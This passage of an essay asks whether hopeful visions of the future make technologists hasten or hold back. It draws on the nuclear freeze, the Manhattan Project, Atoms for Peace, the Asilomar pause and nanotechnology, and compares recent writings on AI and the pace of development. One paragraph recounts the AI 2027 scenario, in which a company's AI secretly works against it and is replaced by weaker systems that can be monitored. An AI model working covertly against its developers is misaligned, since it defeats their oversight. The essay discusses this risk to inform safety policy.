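The movement probably made it politically difficult for Reagan to refuse talks, and Gorbachev then made agreement possible. It is harder to credit the campaign with the treaties themselves, because it was already shrinking when the two leaders negotiated them. Gorbachev also had a reason to cut military spending regardless of the campaign, because the Soviet economy was struggling. In any case, the votes, polls and worried officials are evidence that political pressure worked, but they don't show that the people who applied it had pictured a better world.

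### Imagining a world without weapons

The sociologist and peace activist Elise Boulding thought the peace movement badly needed a picture of a disarmed world. In *A Disarmed World*, Boulding (1977) recalls a week-long seminar on the subject in Denmark in 1963. The economists there produced a lot of analysis, but "not one word about what the future would look like".

Boulding had translated *The Image of the Future*, in which the Dutch sociologist Fred Polak argued that societies flourish when they have visions of a future quite different from the present. As she explains in an article for the Context Institute, Polak thought that change came when people were optimistic about the world and believed in human power, and that people who were pessimistic and felt helpless could no longer see beyond the present. His theory is about fatalism in whole civilisations, and it is hard to test against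 history. Hopeful images may be a result of flourishing rather than its cause, and images that nobody acted on have probably left few traces.

Boulding and her colleague Warren Ziegler turned the theory into a workshop. Her biographer, Morrison (2013), in *Imaging a Fossil Free Future*, used Boulding's notes to adapt it to climate change, and describes what participants do:

1. They recall a happy memory in detail, to practise imagining.
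2. They choose three or four hopes for the world in 30 years' time.
3. They imagine stepping through a gap in a thick hedge into that future. The hedge closes behind them, and they leave their present worries on the other side.
4. They look around, question the people they meet and draw what they see. Nobody asks yet whether it is practical.
5. In small groups, they compare their pictures, look for problems that the new world might cause and combine the pictures into one account of how it works.
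6. Still speaking from the future, they "remember" how the world got there, working back year by year to the present.
7. They decide what each of them will do in the coming week, month and year.

The last two steps give participants a route and a personal role, which idealised fantasies usually lack. Participants also imagine the ideal before they return to the present, which is the order that worked in Fernando and colleagues' experiment on utopias. But they consider obstacles only briefly and near the end, whereas mental contrasting devotes half of the exercise to the main obstacle.

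In *A Journey into the Future*, Boulding (2002) describes a one-day version in a Massachusetts prison, where she set the future only ten years ahead, in 2010. The prisoners drew lakes, sunlight and people dancing. In their imagined history, an Earth Survival Organization replaced the United Nations in 2002, people made contact with beings in outer space in 2003, and the last nuclear weapons were gone by 2009. When the prisoners chose what they would do themselves, by far the most common theme was inner peace and personal development, though prisoners have few other options. Their imagined history shows that people can work backwards from a vivid future without finding a credible route to it.

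There is very little evidence about what the workshops achieved. Boulding writes that they "actually empowered people in their peace activism", but gives no figures. *Image and action in peace building* (Boulding, 1988) presents three groups as examples and discusses how the intensity of the imagining related to readiness to act. Three examples can't show whether the workshops made anyone more active, since people who spend a weekend imagining peace are probably active already. Utrecht University's *Visioning and societal transformation* (2025) states more confidently that visions very different from the present can inspire action, but adds that they often have little influence on decisions.

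Some participants were diplomats and soldiers, so the workshops reached people inside the institutions that Boulding wanted to change. She found that their drawings showed much the same clean, green world as everyone else's. Knowing what they did when they went back to work would be more useful.

Anyone could join the Freeze by signing a petition in a minute, while the full workshop required a weekend and a trained facilitator. The two could have complemented each other, with the Freeze attracting newcomers and the workshops keeping committed activists going. NTI (2025), an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, now advises campaigners to combine urgency with hope and offer a clear but realistic vision.

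### The soft energy path

People who opposed nuclear power in the 1970s had to explain what they would build instead. Lovins (1976), in *Energy Strategy*, gave them an answer by comparing two paths for the United States over the next 50 years. The hard path continued past trends, with a rapid expansion of large, centralised power plants. The soft path combined efficiency with a gradual shift to renewable energy. According to the Asahi Glass Foundation, Lovins stopped asking how to supply more energy and asked how to supply what each task needs most cheaply. To keep a house warm, a hard-path planner builds a power station to run electric heaters, while a soft-path planner first insulates the loft.

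The article quickly changed the public argument by giving opponents of reactors an alternative to argue for. Two Senate committees held a joint hearing on alternative energy strategies that December. According to Mother Earth News' *The Plowboy Interview*, hardly anyone outside energy policy had heard of the 29-year-old Lovins in late 1976, but within a year his name was in *The New York Times* and *Science*. In November 1977, the environmental group Friends of the Earth reprinted his article in what its founder called "The Most Important Issue We've Ever Published".

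Specialists were harder to win over. *Soft vs hard energy paths* collects ten critical essays, one of them titled "A Path Too Soft to Travel". Not all the critics defended nuclear power. Aden and Marjorie Meinel, who called the soft path partly an illusion, had proposed vast solar power stations in the desert. According to CCNR's *The Hard and Soft Energy Paths*, industry experts scorned Lovins's scenario as hopelessly unrealistic, but events turned out much closer to his forecasts than to theirs. CCNR is not a neutral source, since it campaigns against nuclear power, but Americans do now use far less energy than planners once expected. Most of that energy still comes from fossil fuels.

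It is less clear how much of this the article caused. Lovins has written that policy was stuck and that nobody had set out a coherent alternative before the article. But American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors by 1975, a year before it appeared. High oil prices and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 would also have pushed planners towards efficiency and away from nuclear power. The soft path probably did more to help people make sense of these events and see what they could do next than to change the country's course.

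Lovins offered engineers different things to build that would still heat homes and run factories, rather than asking them to stop building. The equivalent in AI would be a detailed plan for getting many of the expected medical benefits from systems much less dangerous than superintelligence. Delaying superintelligence would then mean giving up fewer benefits in the meantime, so a builder could favour waiting without valuing the eventual goal any less.

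### Popper's objection

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued against complete plans for a future society. He thought people who fix on an ideal will judge every action by whether it brings the ideal closer. Because the ideal is far off, the people who make sacrifices for it may never benefit, and planners will treat their complaints as obstacles. People with different ideals also have no scientific way to settle which is right, so they are tempted to use force. Popper preferred to fight particular evils, such as poverty, through limited reforms, because people can agree on such reforms more easily and correct their mistakes as they go.

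His objection closely parallels a problem in the decision model, where a builder who expects paradise can treat almost any harm to people now as trivial. The danger also applies to cautious people, because someone who values the distant future highly enough could justify very harsh controls on research for the sake of safety. Boulding had a related worry. She noticed that most past visions described conquest of nature, land, people or ideas, and she searched ancient texts for peaceful alternatives, such as a garden whose abundance everyone shares.

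Defenders of positive visions can reply that a vision may be partial and open to revision. The Freeze specified only the next step, so people could support it whether they wanted to eventually abolish nuclear weapons or keep them. Lovins gave projections that anyone could later compare with actual American energy use. A vision of AI could likewise describe one institution, such as an inspectorate, and name the results that would show it was failing. It could also state which risks would not be worth taking even to cure a disease.

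This reply answers much of Popper's objection, but the more a vision leaves open, the less readers can picture, and vividness is a large part of what is supposed to make positive visions persuasive. The Freeze managed with little vividness because fear motivated its supporters.

### Remembering the winners

People write books about successful movements and commemorate them, which makes it easy to overrate whatever those movements had in common. Suppose nine in ten movements have an inspiring vision, whether they win or lose. Someone who studied only the winners would find that 90 percent of them had a vision, even though having one made no difference. *Strategy and Success in the Nuclear Disarmament Movement* (2025) points out that, more often than not, the dangers people recognise produce no mass response. To test whether visions help, historians would need to compare movements that had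 similar resources and faced similar dangers, some with a positive vision and some without.

The Freeze is also a biased choice because its demand had broad appeal from the start, whereas slowing AI development could require some people to give up things they value. Americans who voted for a freeze lost no income by doing so, but an engineer who votes for a pause at her own company may lose her bonus and perhaps her job.

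### Outsiders and insiders

Forsberg's plan for 1980 to 1984 was to win over peace groups, then major interest groups, then the general public, and finally to bring the issue into elections. The plan had no stage for persuading weapons designers, since the campaign could succeed without them if the government gave different orders. A public movement for slower AI could work the same way. Binding rules would restrain even developers who weren't persuaded by a vision of the future, and would give them less reason to fear that rivals would build anyway. Such a movement would still need politicians who respond to it. Heaney finds that the Democratic Party may have been more responsive to antinuclear protest than the Republican Party, which held the White House throughout the 1980s.

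Reagan was an insider with a positive vision of his own. He wanted a world without nuclear weapons, and in the autumn of 1983 he startled his secretary of state by suggesting that he might propose abolishing them to the Soviet leader. Earlier that year, he had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build a shield that would make nuclear missiles useless. *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* treats the programme as a new difficulty for the campaigners, who now faced a president promising safety from nuclear weapons through new technology. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons, but the talks collapsed because Reagan refused to confine work on the shield to the laboratory.

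## Earlier scientists and engineers who faced the choice

Reagan could order work on a missile shield, but scientists and engineers had to do it. People in their position can refuse, slow down or ask for rules. In four well-known cases, the people developing or promoting a technology had both a good future and a serious danger in view:

| Case | Good future | Danger | Rival | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
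| Manhattan Project, 1942–45 | A quick end to the war, then lasting peace | A nuclear arms race | Germany, later the Soviet Union | Nearly all kept building |
| Atoms for Peace, from 1953 | Abundant electricity, better medicine and farming | More countries with the bomb | The Soviet Union | Spread the technology, then tightened controls |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | New medicines | New infectious organisms | Other laboratories | Paused some experiments, then resumed under rules |
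| Molecular nanotechnology, from 1986 | Cheap goods, an end to disease | Runaway self-copying machines, new weapons | Hostile states | Mostly pursued other research under the same name |

### Why most of the atomic scientists stayed

Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project, the US-led effort that built the first atomic bombs, because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first. One of them was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came from Britain to the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that he no longer had a reason to be there once it became evident, in late 1944, that Germany had abandoned its bomb project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

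Rotblat wondered why others who had joined for the same reason did not leave too. In conversations at the time and long afterwards, he heard three main explanations:

- They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right. This was the most common reason.
- They thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly.
- They feared that leaving would damage their careers.

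He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it. Of the three explanations, only the second involves a better future, and that future was months away. A vision of the world in 1975 would have done little to satisfy the scientists' curiosity or protect their careers.

Rotblat's example could not influence his colleagues because they did not know why he had left Los Alamos. Security officers had a thick file of allegations that he planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Their chief conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to explain why he was leaving, so the official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. In some of the race models, restraint lasts only if rivals can see it, and even Rotblat's friends at Los Alamos could not see his.

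By then the rival had also changed. In March 1944, Rotblat heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Groves too had a good future in mind, one that depended on the United States staying ahead. A year later, he wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that keeping the country's lead in atomic weapons would greatly increase the chances of preserving world peace.

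### The peace that Bohr had in mind

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr imagined a different peace. He escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943, learned about the project in Britain and foresaw an arms race with the Soviet Union. But he also thought so great a danger might push governments to cooperate. *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950) quotes his wartime proposals. He wanted the United States and Britain to consult their Soviet ally before anyone used the bomb. Under his proposals, every country would open its major industrial and military projects to international control, and all would share in the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

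Roosevelt listened sympathetically, but Churchill angrily rejected the idea, according to CERN Courier. The agreement they signed in September 1944, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill “Tube Alloys” Deal* (1944), ruled out telling the world about the bomb and called for enquiries into Bohr's activities. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, later wrote in The New York Review of Books that they had misunderstood Bohr, who had wanted a private approach to Stalin first and a public announcement only if that went well.

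Bohr had more success with the people building the bomb. Oppenheimer recalled that Bohr "made the enterprise seem hopeful, when many were not free of misgiving", and that everyone wanted to share his hope. This is unusually direct testimony about how a positive vision affected worried builders, and it suggests the vision helped them carry on.

Rotblat listened to Bohr as well. Bohr used to come to his room to hear the BBC news, and sometimes stayed to talk about the arms race he feared. Rotblat remembered these talks as adding to his doubts. He seems to have responded mainly to the danger Bohr described, and left, while others responded mainly to the hope and stayed. But both men were writing decades later, and each had a decision to justify.

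In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Robert R. Wilson's Interview* (1982), the physicist describes a meeting he called at Los Alamos in early 1945 to discuss why scientists there were still making a bomb when Germany was nearly beaten. Oppenheimer warned him not to hold the meeting, then came and dominated it. He pointed out that governments would soon gather in San Francisco to set up the United Nations, and the group of about twenty agreed that it would be bad for those governments to plan the peace without knowing about the bomb. The group also suspected that the military would keep the weapon secret after the war unless somebody had demonstrated it, and they decided to finish it.

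Here the hope of lasting peace became an argument for working faster, because the San Francisco conference gave the scientists a deadline. But this argument may not have been their real motive. Wilson himself called it a "rationalization", and the scientists kept working after the conference ended in June, three weeks before the first test.

Oppenheimer gave his explanation that November in a speech now published as *Farewell, Los Alamos* (2023). He listed fear of the enemy, curiosity, a sense of adventure and the belief that developing the bomb in the United States was less likely to lead to disaster than developing it anywhere else. Anthropic's staff, as Coxon described them, reason about their company in much the same way. Oppenheimer thought all these motives were genuine, but that the scientists had really built the bomb out of "organic necessity". In his view, people who believe it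 is good to find out how the world works cannot stop such a thing. He had little patience with those who avoided the subject of weapons by talking about the benefits of atomic energy.

### The scientists who asked for restraint

A committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory tried to change how the government would use the bomb. In *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), they proposed demonstrating it to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could then offer to give up the weapon if others agreed to effective controls.

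The Franck Report suggested rationing uranium ore as the simplest way to control nuclear weapons. This would have made nuclear power impossible, but according to the report, the world could still have the main benefits of nuclear research, because laboratories and industry would get plenty of radioactive materials. The scientists were prepared to give up nuclear power, which they saw as the most dangerous part of the future they hoped for. Lovins later took a similar approach to energy.

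Franck and colleagues also argued that if an arms race was bound to come, the United States had every reason to delay its start, which is the opposite of what Mechanize concludes from inevitability. They wanted to hold off only on using the bomb, because using it would show other countries that it worked. In the meantime, American scientists would keep developing the technology and extend their lead.

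A panel of four senior scientists, including Oppenheimer, rejected the demonstration. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, they wrote that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". Many of their colleagues disagreed. In July 1945, Farrington Daniels, the Chicago laboratory's director, polled 150 of its scientists. *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945) records that only 15 percent wanted the military to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective. The most popular option, chosen by 46 percent, was a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender.

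Scientists in Chicago and Los Alamos had similar hopes for international control. But the Chicago scientists had finished most of their share of the work and had time to think about the consequences, while those at Los Alamos were at their busiest. Workload may therefore explain more of the difference between the two groups than their hopes do.

Scientists did propose alternative futures, but nearly all of them included a finished bomb. Bohr wanted talks before anyone used it, Wilson's group wanted to reveal it, and Franck's committee wanted to control it. Physicists who knew how widely their colleagues abroad understood fission would have found a future without the bomb hard to believe in.

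### Atoms for Peace

After the war, talks on international control failed and the arms race began. In his *Atoms for Peace Speech* to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower described the danger, including American bombs 25 times as powerful as the first ones, and then offered a brighter prospect (Eisenhower, 1953). He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would use it in medicine and farming, and above all to provide "abundant electrical energy in the power-starved areas of the world".

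Both Bohr and Franck's committee had wanted strict controls before countries developed atomic energy freely. Eisenhower considered it a great virtue of his plan that it could start without a complete inspection system, which the United States and the Soviet Union had failed to agree on. *The Nuclear Power Bargain*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that the shared stock of material never came about. Instead, the United States and other countries supplied reactors, fuel and training.

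India's bomb is the clearest example of what went wrong with Atoms for Peace. According to Foreign Policy In Focus, the plutonium for India's 1974 nuclear test came from a reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. More than 1,100 Indian scientists had trained at American facilities since 1955. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the United States distributed over 25 tons of highly enriched uranium, which can be used in bombs, to 30 countries under programmes linked to Atoms for Peace. The Soviet Union exported another 11 tons under a similar programme. In *Atoms for Peace*, Weiss (2003) considers it settled that the American programme accelerated the spread of nuclear weapons.

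Statistical studies disagree about whether this happened more generally. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in making a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists seemed to raise the risk. But a government that already wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help, so existing weapons ambitions may explain some of the link.

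Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, found that 28 countries had built, begun or inherited power reactors without seeking nuclear weapons. Only five countries had an energy programme before they started a weapons programme. Without adjusting for other factors, countries with power reactors running or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance per year of starting a weapons programme, against 0.20 percent for other countries. That difference could be due to chance, and Miller found no clear link in any of his nine analyses that allowed for wealth, industry and security threats. Weapons programmes are so rare that he could have missed a modest effect, although seven of the nine estimates were in the direction of lower risk.

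The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Miller deliberately left out research reactors, such as the one that supplied India's plutonium, while Fuhrmann counted all kinds of help. It is quite possible that research reactors and training made bombs easier to build, while power stations added little further risk.

Miller argues that the link between nuclear energy and nuclear weapons is weak because a country with power reactors attracts the attention of foreign intelligence agencies and has more to lose from sanctions, since it may depend on other countries for fuel. Governments created many of these restraints because they feared that nuclear energy would spread the bomb, so Miller describes the fear as partly a self-defeating prophecy. In 1978, four years after India's nuclear test, the United States began requiring countries that bought its nuclear exports to accept safeguards,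 such as inspections, on all their nuclear facilities. Other major suppliers followed in 1992.

Eisenhower's speech also prepared the way for the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty and led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* sets these achievements against the aid that India, Israel and Pakistan diverted to weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stronger Measures Needed to Prevent Proliferation* adds that India and Israel would eventually have built bombs without the help. Even if that is true, the help could have let them do so years earlier.

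The programme probably sped up a few weapons programmes, and the safeguards that grew out of it probably held back others. In the 1950s, governments used the promise of cheap electricity as a reason to share technology before strong controls existed. Under the treaty, they used much the same promise as a reward for countries that gave up the bomb and accepted inspections. A positive vision of AI could also serve as a reward if countries or companies got access to the benefits only by keeping to agreed limits.

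The engineers and scientists who spread the technology had been warned of the danger. In 1946, a panel that included Oppenheimer said that atomic weapons and peaceful atomic energy required the same industry. But governments made most of the export decisions, so Atoms for Peace is weaker evidence than the Manhattan Project of how individual technologists choose.

### The pause in genetic engineering

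In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. They expected great benefits, such as bacteria that could make human insulin. They also worried that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from such a virus into a common gut bacterium, but he postponed the experiment after colleagues objected.

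In July 1974, Berg and ten other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria. The scientists also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do. As far as anyone knows, all researchers observed the pause.

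About 140 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for experiments they estimated to be riskier. These precautions included more secure laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, issued rules in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978, and patients could buy it within a few years.

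Several things made the pause easier than a pause in AI would be. The field was small, and the letter's signers included some of the people best placed to do the experiments, who held off themselves while asking rivals to wait. Most of the researchers depended on public money, so funders could enforce the rules that followed. Few companies had a stake in the work. Stanford University and the University of California did apply for a patent on a key technique in November 1974, during the pause, but Genentech, the first major company built on the technology, was not founded until 1976. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that such an agreement would come too late once company scientists dominated a field.

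The halt was also short and clearly defined. It lasted about seven months, covered only certain experiments and led to a meeting where researchers could expect to settle the conditions for resuming. Patients with diabetes already had insulin from pigs and cattle, so they did not need the new technology to stay alive. In the decision model's terms, a few months' delay did very little harm and gave the biologists time to design safer experiments.

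High hopes for the field may have made these biologists more cautious. An accident could have turned the public against all of their research, and those who expected the most from it had the most to lose. But they also feared that politicians would impose stricter rules if they did nothing, and lawyers at Asilomar warned them that they might be liable for injuries. High hopes didn't make everyone cautious, either. James Watson, who had signed the letter calling for the pause, argued at Asilomar for ending it without new restrictions.

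### Nanotechnology without the assemblers

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined assemblers, machines the size of large molecules that would build almost anything, including copies of themselves, by joining molecules in precise positions. Goods would become very cheap, and tiny machines would repair damaged cells, ending most disease and even ageing. But if self-copying machines escaped, they might consume the living world, a disaster that became known as "grey goo". A state that controlled assemblers might also dominate the others.

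Drexler took the danger seriously but did not propose a halt. He doubted that a worldwide ban would hold, and thought that if democracies stopped, they would leave the technology to less scrupulous states. He wanted democracies to stay ahead and prepare defences. In the same year he helped to found the Foresight Institute, which now runs the Existential Hope programme. His book vividly described a paradise and a catastrophe, and also warned of a rival getting ahead. He seems to have based his view of speed on his fear of that rival.

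Funders mostly responded to the promised benefits of nanotechnology. When President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, he spoke of materials with ten times the strength of steel and of detecting tumours when they were only a few cells across. He proposed spending about $500 million in the first year. The money went mainly to chemistry, materials science and electronics, not to assemblers. A few months later, Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in a widely read essay for *Wired* for giving up some kinds of research altogether, and cited grey goo among his reasons.

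Joy's essay alarmed people who had just won public money for nanotechnology. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry and a leading supporter of the initiative, argued that assemblers could not work because the "fingers" they would need to handle atoms would be too fat for the available space, and atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that living cells already use molecular machines to build proteins. In an exchange published in 2003, Smalley accused Drexler and his supporters of frightening children.

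Smalley's scientific objection was serious but also convenient. If assemblers were impossible, nobody had to worry about grey goo, and research on stronger materials could continue without a debate about catastrophe. Congress committed $3.7 billion to nanotechnology that December. Drexler and Chris Phoenix later argued that molecular factories would not need machines that could copy themselves in the wild, and Drexler regretted having made grey goo so prominent.

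The episode is weak evidence about restraint because nobody was close to building an assembler, so nobody had to decide whether to stop. It is better evidence about how people read visions of the future. Drexler presented abundance and danger as results of the same machine, but his readers could accept the promise of abundance while dismissing both the machine and the danger. Readers of a story about AI in 2045 might likewise remember the cure for Alzheimer's disease and forget the inspectors.

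### How much four cases can settle

People had a bright prospect in view in all four cases, whether they hurried or held back. The biologists paused, but few of the people who listened to Bohr followed Rotblat, so such prospects do not always make builders hasty or always make them careful. The biologists could agree on a halt with the people most likely to overtake them, and they knew roughly when it would end. The scientists at Los Alamos could not negotiate with Germany or the Soviet Union, and security officers discouraged them from even discussing the question among themselves.

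These differences are a plausible explanation, but the cases also differed in many other ways. One group was at war and another was not, and the biologists would have been among the first victims of an accident in their own laboratories. Four cases are too few to separate so many possible causes. As with the social movements, famous cases may not be typical, and much of the evidence about motives comes from people explaining their own conduct long afterwards.

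The four cases also offer no comparison, because every group had a good future in mind. Historians could look for developers who feared a disaster and expected few benefits from their technology, and check whether they stopped more often. But a technology with few expected benefits would probably attract less money and weaker rivals, which would make it easier to stop regardless of what future its developers imagined.

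## What written visions of a good AI future say about speed

Drexler described abundance, catastrophe and a hostile rival in one book, and concluded that democracies should stay ahead. Since 2023, people who hope that AI will go well have published visions with many of the same elements, but disagree about pace. Some want more speed, some want a long delay, and others describe the good future without discussing how soon anyone should build it.

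### Seven visions compared

The investor Marc Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Six weeks later Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, published a more cautious essay, *My techno-optimism*. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace* in 2024, and Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, published *The Gentle Singularity* in 2025.

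The other visions are scenarios. In 2025, the Foresight Institute published *AI Pathways*, a pair of scenarios by Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, has two endings, and the leading company slows down in one of them. In July 2026, the same group published a recommendation, *AI 2040*.

| Vision | How concrete the good future is | Main obstacles | Who must act | Conclusion about pace |
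|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's manifesto | Low: endless growth and abundance | Regulation, caution, stagnation | Entrepreneurs and engineers | Go faster, because delay costs lives |
| *My techno-optimism* | Moderate: kinds of technology to favour | Dangers peculiar to AI, power in few hands | Builders in many places | Speed up defences, take special care with AI |
| Amodei | High for medicine, lower for politics and work | Slow experiments, poor data, autocracies | Companies, governments and the public | Rapid benefits once powerful AI exists, no advice on when to build it |
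| Altman | Moderate: dated milestones, little daily life | Alignment, concentrated power, lost jobs | AI companies, within limits that society sets | Progress will keep accelerating |
| Foresight Institute | High: two futures with timelines | Incentives, liability, trade-offs | Whoever chooses which systems to build | No single recommendation |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | High: month by month, then year by year | Deceptive AI, a close Chinese rival, power grabs | One company and the US government | A slowdown of a few months, which the forecasters do not recommend as a plan |
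| *AI 2040* | Very high: year by year, with supplements | Distrust between rivals, hidden chips, alignment | The US and Chinese governments | Delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 |

Of the seven visions, the vaguest favors the fastest development and the most detailed proposes the longest delay. Seven texts are too few to establish a pattern, but a link between detail and delay is plausible, because writers who want delay have to explain who would enforce it, while those who want speed can leave the details to markets.

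### Visions that favour speed or expect it

Andreessen makes the bluntest case against delay, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calling the resulting deaths "a form of murder". Fortune (2023) asked in reply about the lives AI could end. In the decision model's terms, Andreessen counts what people lose by waiting but leaves out the risk that waiting could remove. A developer can agree with him that AI will save lives and still favour delay if she thinks it may also kill everyone.

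Marc Andreessen doesn't think AI progress is inevitable, though. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023) quotes him as saying that AI can save lives "if we let it". If AI were coming whatever people did, nobody could be guilty of preventing it. His manifesto appeals to impatience, but he shares the aim of making people more hopeful with the non-profits that promote positive visions. On its page for *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), his firm presents the manifesto as a challenge to prevailing pessimism about technology. The Future of Life Institute also complains that stories about the future are too gloomy, but it campaigns for restraint, so wanting people to be more hopeful evidently doesn't commit anyone to a view on speed.

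Amodei's view is harder to classify. He predicts that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He reasons that major discoveries, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, come perhaps once a year and drive more than half of the field's progress, and that a larger number of talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because cells take time to grow and scientists have to repeat their experiments.

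Amodei sets aside the question of when powerful AI will arrive and measures time from the point when it exists. He adds in a footnote that the pace he describes is probably near the limit of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence, which could make a reader cautious. But he also hopes that disease will one day sound to his friends' children the way scurvy sounds to people now, and a reader with children may well think about how many years that will take. Every cure in his account depends on powerful AI, so on his assumptions, building it a year later would delay every cure by a year.

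He wrote the essay partly because he thinks fear does not motivate people enough. In January, Fortune (2026) reported on his companion essay about the dangers. He later called for a slower pace, so his hopeful essay was a poor guide to the speed he came to favour.

Altman treats acceleration as a fact, writing that "the takeoff has started" and that AI may soon do a decade's worth of research in a year or even a month. He suggests solving alignment and then making superintelligence cheap and widely available. That order could imply a wait, but he doesn't explain what companies should do if alignment takes longer than expected. He closes by wishing that we "scale smoothly, exponentially and uneventfully through superintelligence", which a company could not do if it had to stop for two years to fix a safety problem.

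### Slower routes to the same benefits

Buterin accepts much of the case for speed. In *My techno-optimism*, he argues that delaying technology has "very high costs", but that AI deserves unique care. He proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone more power to attack or dominate, such as better vaccines and more secure software. According to Unchained, he objects to plans that give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and trust it to act wisely.

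Defensive acceleration gives engineers something to build, as Lovins's soft energy path did, but it doesn't by itself slow AI. Critics add that people usually develop defences after a danger has appeared, and with superintelligence there might be no second attempt. In a follow-up, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Buterin suggested that if legal liability proved too weak, governments could prepare the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment.

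Petrini and Erkers turned d/acc into one of the two *AI Pathways* scenarios. In the other, "tool AI", powerful systems with little ability to act on their own, provides many of the benefits people expect from AGI. A hospital might use such a system to design a drug, but not to run the trials, order the ingredients or deal with the regulator unsupervised. If tools could deliver most of the cures people hope to get from AGI, people would lose less by postponing it. The Foresight Institute presents both futures as possibilities to discuss, so a reader who likes the tools could also conclude that companies should develop them as fast as they can.

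The slowdown in *AI 2027* is short. A fictional American company finds signs that its best AI system is working against it, and in October 2027 a whistleblower leaks a memo about them to the press. A committee of company leaders and officials then votes 6–4 to slow down, and the company falls back on weaker systems that it can monitor. Its Chinese rival catches up. By April 2028, six months after the vote, the company has built superintelligence, although some of its safety researchers beg for more time.

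The two countries then reach a treaty, and by 2029 doctors can cure many more diseases. The forecasters wrote this ending as their best guess at how people might keep control after a late change of course, and they think it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They warn against treating it as a model and concluding that a few months of caution are enough.

*AI 2040* is their attempt at a plan they would endorse. Scott Alexander, an essayist who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) how the delay works:

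1. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips.
2. They trace the existing chips and find an estimated 98.5 percent of them.
3. They move those chips to data centres that the other country can inspect.
4. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger AI under a limit that both countries raise together.
5. In the mid-2030s, the countries pause at AI about as capable as the most brilliant people, and use it to work on alignment.
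6. Around 2040, once they are confident that AI is safe, they let it go further.

The plan addresses the fear of rivals. China agrees partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The forecasters would not wait much longer than 2040 because treaties tend to collapse and dangerous AI becomes cheaper to train every year. They estimate that a country that secretly kept 1.5 percent of the chips would need somewhat more than a decade to build AI that gave it a decisive advantage.

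During the years of waiting, AI at the level of human geniuses cures cancer by 2035, and each American receives a yearly payment that grows from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Alexander tells accelerationists that even this slower path would bring faster change than the fast one they imagine. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that the group were "not exactly de-growthers".

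The cures Amodei describes come from much the same kind of AI. In 2024, he thought they might arrive in 7 to 12 years on an aggressive timetable, or between 2031 and 2036. The cancer cure in *AI 2040* falls within that range, five years before superintelligence. Both dates are guesses, but if they are roughly right, someone who wants the cures has little reason to rush to build AI more advanced than the kind that would find them.

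This could change the decision about speed considerably. In the earlier worked example, a developer who valued the good outcome at 2,000 years of present life launched at once, because a year's delay removed 0.5 points of risk but had drawbacks equivalent to about 0.76 points. If safer AI made up for half of those drawbacks, they would fall to about 0.38 points, and she would wait.

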